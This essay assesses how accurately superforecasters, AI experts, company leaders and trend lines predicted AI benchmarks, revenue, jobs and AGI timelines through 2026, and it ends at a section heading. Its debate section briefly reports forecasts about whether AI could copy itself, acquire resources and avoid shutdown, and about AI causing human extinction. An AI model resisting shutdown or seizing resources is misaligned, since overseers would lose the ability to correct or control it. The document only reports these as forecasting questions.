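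The LEAP question was whether AI would outperform superforecasters, but there is better evidence that AI has matched them. Superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so comparing them with later AI systems requires an adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The Metaculus Cup needs no such adjustment because people and AI systems answer the same questions. On 20 August 2026, an AI system led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best people. By November, Alexander considered specialised AI systems equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

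Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the superforecasters thought the benchmark favoured AI, so their relatively early date does not mean that they had a high opinion of AI. The benchmark had many questions about weather, sport and finance, and so many AI systems entered that one might eventually win by luck. The superforecasters were predicting how the question would resolve, as Mayland had done with the Millennium Prize.

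Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also stressed in that February article that the superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on the market questions, but that lead was gone five months later.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Some forecasters predicted AI benchmark results well in 2025. The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

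| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a set standard of human expert performance. The starting scores include results for o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so some participants made their forecasts before seeing those results.

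Participants' forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Some participants noted that the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This was a reasonable argument about how the question would resolve, but it led them to underestimate the result.

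The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3's result were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other in the overall median. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote the review had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% would have been a sensible forecast. In hindsight, the analyst attributed this high expectation partly to overreacting to o3, which had raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. The LEAP experts, who answered months later, forecast 31%, which was too low.

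The participants were also fairly well calibrated. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark.

Among these forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later, so the results do not show that people who expect AI to advance quickly make better forecasts. The survey also looked only about a year ahead. LEAP's experts were off by ten points on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and their forecasts did not fail badly until 2026.

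### Forecasting something that has already happened

Participants in the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many participants had doubted that AI would give much useful help to people with only basic training.

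Specialists in biology also underestimated AI's abilities. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match virologists on a test of virology skills. Most of the experts expected this around 2030, but AI had already done it.

Neither a base rate nor a trend line can correct this kind of error, because both start from the latest figure, which these forecasters had wrong. The superforecasters who had not heard of Minerva's score in 2022 had the same problem. LEAP shows participants the latest figure with each question, which should prevent most such mistakes, but the figure may be out of date before the survey closes. For example, Mythos's time horizon was twice the figure that LEAP had shown its panel less than three weeks earlier.

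### Researchers, company leaders and Todd's comparison

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen within six months, a forecaster should have expected it in six to 18 months.

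The capability questions only partly support this ranking. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on FrontierMath, the Millennium Prize and the time horizon at the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on eight-hour tasks and ForecastBench. The researchers whose median was 2054 had the closest knowledge of AI of any group but did worst on mathematics.

Company leaders' forecasts look much worse on a simple count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them as misses. Three of the misses were by heads of AI companies:

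- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less careful than most. It also scores predictions without considering how far off they were. It counts a leader's forecast as a miss if the date is one year too early, and would do the same for a researcher's forecast that is 28 years too late, but the first is far more useful for planning.

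Todd's correction is also more generous than it sounds, because it allows events to take three times as long as predicted. Musk made his prediction in December 2024, about a year before its deadline, so by this rule it would not count as wrong until the end of 2027. The leaders' boldest claims, that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, mostly can't be scored yet, and the leaders have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize was more useful because it concerned his own staff's work and named a specific result.

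Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel but also underestimated AI. Of Todd's five formal forecasts that could be checked by October, the results fell within the predicted range for three, while the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low.

Todd gives two main reasons. One was reading benchmark scores in percentage points, which made early gains look negligible. The other was uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the earlier pace. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two, which was sensible when both were plausible, but the faster pace continued. Todd says that both mistakes were corrected by the end of 2025 and that later forecasts were more accurate.

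## Forecasts of AI's effects on business, the economy and politics

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey predicted most of 2025's benchmark scores fairly well, but they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, so a company that earns $1 billion in December has annualised revenue of $12 billion.

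Epoch AI attributes part of the error to an old starting figure. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

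Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion. She concludes in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue, whereas people usually expect the opposite mistake.

A plain trend line did better. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year and projected that it would pass $20 billion by December. Revenue reached about $21 billion. The projection covered only about four months, but it used only past revenue.

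### Revenue in 2026

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. The superforecasters had not assumed the status quo, since their forecast implied that revenue would triple from about $30 billion at the end of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

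By the end of October the total was about $131 billion. Anthropic's share was $81 billion, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion. The table compares the total with three simple forecasts that start from $30 billion.

| Assumption about 2026 | End of October | End of December |
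|---|---|---|
| No change | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Revenue triples, as in 2024 | $75 billion | $90 billion |
| Revenue grows 4.75-fold, as in 2025 | $110 billion | $143 billion |
| Actual | $131 billion | |

Even the fastest of these was too low for October. Cotra's median for December, which includes xAI, was $110 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, which may prove to be the better forecast.

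Trend forecasts for the two companies had large errors, which partly offset each other in the combined trend. If OpenAI's revenue had kept growing 3.2-fold a year, it would have reached about $61 billion by the end of November, but it was about $50 billion. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold a year in mid-2025. At that rate, Anthropic's run rate would have grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $46 billion by October, little more than half the actual figure. Investors had heard that Anthropic itself expected to grow fourfold at most in 2026, but its run rate rose ninefold in ten months.

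Growth may now be slowing. Forlini (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's run rate had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below its own target (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. The combined run rate rose 3.5-fold in the first seven months of the year, then about 25% in the three months to the end of October, a pace of 2.4-fold a year.

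A few months of run rates are weak evidence that a trend has broken, though. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Its run rate rose by about 9% over August and September together and then by 14% in October alone. OpenAI does not explain how it calculates its figure. The kind of revenue that auditors check changes more slowly but shows the same overall growth. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later.

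You and Bye suggest that the surge came from coding agents, which became good enough to attract many customers around the end of 2025. ChatGPT caused a similar surge in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold, and growth then fell to threefold. They also point out that if revenue tripled every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 already looks hard to reach.

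### Output and jobs

Forecasts for the wider economy were far more cautious, and so far they have held up. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper, reports a survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Each group's median forecast was 2.5% annual growth in US output, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

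The Forecasting Research Institute says all three groups expected AI to be much more capable by 2030, and the economists gave a 14% chance to an exceptionally fast scenario. Asked to assume rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks, experts forecast growth of about 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs.

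Todd had also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and finds no large effect on output or employment by October 2026. But forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

AI revenue could quadruple without noticeably affecting economic growth because it is small relative to world output. The two companies added about $100 billion to their run rate in ten months, in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. If every dollar of that were new output, it would add less than 0.1% to the total. This is only a rough guide, because AI may be worth more to its users than they pay for it, and data centres add to output while companies are building them. A forecaster could have been right about both AI revenue and economic growth by extending each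 trend.

These similar forecasts of about 2.5% growth will be hard to score. US growth often varies by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so a single year at 2.5% would not show that AI had added half a point.

Stanford economists who studied US payroll records found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could explain some of the gap. Studies of the whole labour market have found much less sign of disruption. A forecast that AI would have no visible effect on total employment has therefore been right, but the same forecast for junior programmers may have been wrong.

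### METR's trial of programmers

AI experts have sometimes overestimated AI, especially how useful it would be in someone's actual job. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR with 16 programmers. Each listed real tasks from a software project they had worked on for about five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

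The researchers collected forecasts from the programmers and from experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a detailed description of the study. The table shows the forecasts and the result as times for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 46 minutes |
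| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

AI made the programmers' work 19% slower (95% interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. Their forecast beforehand was closer than the experts', though both groups had predicted that AI would speed up the work.

The experts could have defended their forecasts with a base rate, because the forecasts fell between the results of two earlier experiments, which found that AI sped up coding by 21% and 56%. But in the experiment that found 56%, programmers built a very basic web server from scratch, a task AI systems had probably seen many times in training. The METR programmers were changing large, mature projects that they already knew well. The reference class was too broad, and the AI experts were no better than the economists at choosing one.

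METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The interval around each estimate includes zero. METR thinks the estimates are too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people.

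An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this explanation a little support. It finds a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If programmers also withheld from the trial the tasks where they expected the most help, it missed some of the largest gains. By early 2026, METR had concluded that recent models make programmers materially faster (*Progress Report*, 2026).

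It is still unclear how much faster people work with AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but its programmers had overestimated their own speed with AI.

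The experts' forecast of a large speed-up may therefore prove correct, only later than they expected. It was still a poor guide for a company deciding in spring 2025 how many programmers to hire.

### Self-driving cars and radiologists

In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Ford planned to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Neither happened. By 2026 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but people still drove almost all cars.

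Driverless cars had to handle rare situations safely, and the companies needed permission from regulators and trust from the public. In October 2023 a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. A trend line for miles driven without an accident would not have predicted these events.

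Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger scores the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 as a miss. AI became good at finding many conditions in scans, and hospitals now widely use it to do so. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and radiologists were still responsible for diagnoses in 2026. They also plan scans, advise other doctors and talk to patients, so software that reads images does only part of their job.

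Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do much more accurately than how hospitals would use it. A forecaster who knew nothing about neural networks but started from how slowly hospitals usually change would have predicted employment better.

### Two scenarios, claim by claim

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the next five years, *What 2026 Looks Like*, lets readers compare technical and social forecasts by the same person. Nardo (2026) examines its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, using Kokotajlo's own review and an independent one.

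| Forecast from 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chatbots learn to write notes to themselves, then become agents that work in groups | Right |
| By 2023, revenue can pay for training runs of over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
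| AI propaganda surges | Much less than he feared |
| The internet splits into ideological blocks, such as a Christian one | Wrong |
| Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Not as predicted |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Probably wrong, he says |

This is an impressive record for a story written over a weekend, more than a year before ChatGPT. All four misses depend on AI changing what people believe or read, so one mistaken assumption about persuasion could account for most of them. Some of the successes are not really technical, such as those about revenue and the companies' control over what chatbots say.

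Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario's record by autumn 2026 was similar.

| AI 2027 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies in early 2026 | Largely right |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index |
| The leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $71 billion |
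| China brings its AI laboratories and computing power together by mid-2026 | Wrong: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |
| Many more Americans name AI as a top concern | Little change in the survey chosen to check this |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff | Not yet, in the forecasters' judgement |

The project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the story takes between 13 and 17 months. The forecasters are grading themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they average them. They had described the scenario as the single most likely course of events, and most of their median forecasts were later, so events can run somewhat slower than the scenario without showing that the forecasters were too optimistic.

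The pace estimate also doesn't cover the scenario's predictions about China's laboratories or public opinion, which can't be described as 20% late. China's government, for example, had not made the decision that the scenario expected, and it may never make it.

### Why some effects follow a curve and others don't

Revenue is the sum of many separate purchases. Suppose a hundred companies are each 70% likely to buy an AI product. The seller can expect about 70 sales, and each refusal loses only one. Many other uses of AI need several people to agree, and any of them can block the use. In a hypothetical example, a hospital can let AI diagnose patients on its own only if the regulator, the insurer, the managers and the doctors all accept it. If each is 70% likely to do so within five years and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Better AI might make each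 of them more willing, but a forecaster who tracked only its accuracy would expect adoption too soon.

Legal and political outcomes often depend on a single decision by a few people, which gives forecasters no trend to extend. For example, there was no trend in mergers between Chinese laboratories to extrapolate to mid-2026.

Nardo argues that people who took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously had an advantage over other forecasters while the main uncertainty about AI was technical. Nardo says the course of AI now depends increasingly on questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate, how the public will react to warning signs, and whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Nardo expects good technical forecasters to have little advantage on these questions.

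Extending revenue's past growth worked about as well in 2025 and 2026 as extending benchmark trends, and better than asking superforecasters. This makes revenue the best counterexample to Nardo's view that the economy is among the subjects that are harder to predict. Nardo's own list of Kokotajlo's successes, which are mostly technical, includes a revenue forecast. The useful distinction therefore seems to be between quantities measured for years and one-off decisions, whether or not the subject is technical. OpenAI's recent revenue plateau partly supports Nardo's view, because an unpopular model and strong competitors can slow one company's revenue growth while AI as a whole keeps improving.

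Nardo also notes that forecasts have become less precise. *What 2026 Looks Like* described one future five years ahead, while *AI 2027*, written by a team, looked about two years ahead and still had two endings. This is weaker evidence, because a single story can be precise and wrong, and a forecaster who gives two endings may only be more honest about what they don't know. A bigger problem is that the AI Futures Project now bases its dates on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. If a government slows AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether those forecasts were right.

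Political questions about AI can still be forecast. Only a few percent of bills introduced in the US Congress become law, which is a sensible starting point for forecasting a bill about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on similar questions about laws, leaders and treaties, but no one has compared their accuracy with that of AI experts on a good set of questions about the politics of AI.

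One small result favours the status quo. AI Digest asked survey participants to forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share had been about 0.4%. The median forecast was 2%, and some participants forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people. The actual share was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4. For the end of 2026, Cotra again forecast 2%, with a one-in-five chance of 7% or more.

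## What short-run accuracy shows about forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so the best evidence about whose dates to trust is each group's record on shorter-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the benchmark results that occurred a higher probability than superforecasters did, and they also expected AGI sooner. Their greater accuracy on the benchmarks is a reason to trust their AGI dates if their benchmark and AGI forecasts came from the same understanding of AI, but little reason if the forecasts came from separate beliefs.

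### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlations, and the most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, so someone could score well while misjudging AI. Luck also hides real correlations when there are few questions. Suppose, for illustration, that true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with worry about AI, and that luck halved it to 0.15 in the data. With 169 participants, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a real correlation could easily go undetected. Views on risk also differ from views on timing,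 since a person can expect AGI in 2035 and think it will be safe.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they can't soon be proved wrong. The worried participants also overestimated how worried others were, which fits this explanation. But their forecasts would also be extreme only in the long run if they thought AI would become dangerous only once it was far more capable.

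### What the four AI results are worth

The tournament's four AI results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but only by about 3 to 1 if they count as a single surprise. Both figures come from the ratio of the experts' probability for each outcome to the superforecasters', which was 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for Olympiad gold. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65.

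Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each result would still have surprised someone who already knew the others. The correct total lies between the two figures. Someone who learned in 2022 how well language models would do on MMLU would also have expected high scores on QuALITY, because the same models take both tests. They might still have doubted that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, because that required a further advance in mathematical reasoning. The average ratio is about 2.8, so the total depends on how many separate surprises the four results contained.

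| Separate surprises | Evidence for the experts' forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 23 to 1 |
| 4 | 65 to 1 |

Two seems a reasonable count, one for the general improvement in language models and one for mathematical reasoning.

Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The table shows the combined forecasts of two readers who weight each group by how much they trust it. It generously assumes that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over fully to AGI.

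| Evidence from the four results | Reader who first trusted both groups equally | Reader who first trusted superforecasters ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 7% | 2.8% |
| 8 to 1 | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| 65 to 1 | 8.9% | 7.9% |

The first reader ends up between 7% and 9% whichever ratio is right. The number of separate surprises matters a lot for the second reader, who started with a strong belief in superforecasters' general track record.

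However, neither reader can go above 9%, because that is the higher of the two forecasts. Both groups may have been too low. Someone who had given each of the four AI outcomes a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by about 31 to 1 on the same multiplication.

The 9% is also uncertain because only five AI experts answered the question, so their median is one person's answer (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median among the dozen or so experts from all fields who answered was 3%. If 3% is the right figure for the experts, a reader who trusted both groups equally would start at 2%, and the four results could raise that to at most 3%.

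### One group, several AGI forecasts

Each group's view of AGI also depended heavily on the question asked. The table shows forecasts from the tournament and from an unpaid survey of its participants that ran until February 2023.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
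| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass for human during two hours of determined questioning, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game. A straight line between the superforecasters' two Bostrom forecasts gives about 42% for 2070, but superforecasters gave only 13% when the survey asked about replacing human labour. That gap is much larger than the survey's gap between superforecasters and experts. Some of the difference comes from who answered, since 78 superforecasters took the survey and about 30 answered the Bostrom question.

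The survey answers were sometimes inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

Short-run accuracy is more informative when the short-run quantity is an input to the AGI forecast. For example, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much computation training transformative AI would take, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford it. Putting the superforecasters' forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into the model gives a median date of about 2080, according to Hadshar, compared with Cotra's own 2022 median of 2040. Since the superforecasters' spending forecasts soon proved too low, anyone who accepts the model has a direct reason to move the 2080 date earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*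 similarly discounts the superforecasters' dates because their forecasts of training computation had already failed.

Forecasters who give early AGI a relatively high probability haven't always predicted benchmarks well. In January 2023, Samotsvety, the forecasting group that followed AI closely, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, using a definition based on passing for human in conversation. That was far above either tournament group's forecast on the Bostrom question, yet Samotsvety's 2021 forecasts for MATH had been much too low.

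### Eight weeks of argument

If the experts had forecast AI better because they understood it better, they might have been able to pass that understanding on. They had a good chance to do so in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

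Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and several also had strong forecasting records. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

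The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI from governments and the public. Each side could describe the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that might settle the dispute by 2030, and tested 33 of them. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. But learning the answer would shrink a typical disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

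Progress in many AI capabilities did even less to settle the disagreement. By the participants' own account, then, a run of accurate benchmark forecasts should not change anyone's mind much about the long-run risk. Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. If leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, became half as worried, the worried group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic would not change their forecast.

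The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group gave it 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

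### How much of the sceptics' case was about slow change

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which helps to explain the 2450 date. The sceptics thought that the last few percent of tasks might take much longer than the rest, as they had with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%.

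The study's participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The table shows each group's median forecast for each period. The medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole period.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
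| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The two groups nearly agreed on how likely bad outcomes in general were over a thousand years, so their disagreement was largely about timing. This is what one would expect if the sceptics mainly believed that change is slow.

The two groups disagreed much more about extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For any bad outcome by 2100, the worried group's forecast was less than five times the sceptics'. Slow change seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, even though it might delay extinction more than other harms because extinction probably requires more powerful AI.

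The sceptics must have based much of their case on other arguments. They thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that few of the goals an AI might have would require it, and that people would respond to early signs of danger. They also distrusted long, untested theoretical arguments. Three of them said their main disagreement with the other side was about the long chain of events needed for extinction.

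The worried group also reasoned from a chain, but in theirs many things had to go right for people to survive. This difference in starting point can greatly change the estimate. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of going wrong, the probability of disaster is 3% when all five must go wrong to cause it, and 97% when all five must go right to prevent it.

The worried group also had a reference class. When humans arrived on a new continent, many of its large mammals often died out, and the group thought a more intelligent AI might wipe out humans in the same way. One worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose. Both sides therefore used base rates, but the sceptics took theirs from earlier technologies and human history rather than from the history of other species.

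Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One suggested that the worried group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with the past and could not simply cite precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the worried group's argument was wrong too. This is a fair general warning, but superforecasters had also resisted the experts' higher forecasts of training costs in 2022, and the experts had been closer to the truth.

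### Why the same trend can give different dates

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil had argued that it was decades away. A crucial difference was how well they thought benchmarks measured progress towards AGI.

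Two forecasters could both expect METR's time horizon to keep doubling every seven months and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. If one thinks AGI needs a horizon a thousand times as long as the other does, their dates differ by less than six years, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If their dates differ by decades, they probably disagree about whether the time horizon measures the right abilities at all. One might think, for example, that AGI requires learning a job over several months, and that progress on tidy, self-contained tasks is a poor guide to that.

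AI Digest's 2025 survey fits this explanation, because people with early and late dates forecast benchmarks about equally well. The early group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the late group's averaged +0.059, with higher scores being better. The gap was tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

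People who expected AGI sooner also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. In 2025 this made little difference to their accuracy. The much faster gains on some benchmarks in 2026 might make one group clearly more accurate than the other, but even if that were the group expecting AGI sooner, it would not refute someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

In a small 2025 survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found a similar split between progress and its consequences. It asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

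When the groups then had to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their forecasts came much closer together, at 20.5% and 18%. But the groups stayed far apart on whether society would see extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four events in the survey, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold did not close the gap.

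The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters disagreed among themselves about this. Many superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. The exact medians are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, but the pattern matches the one in the 2023 debate.

### How long-run views had moved by spring 2026

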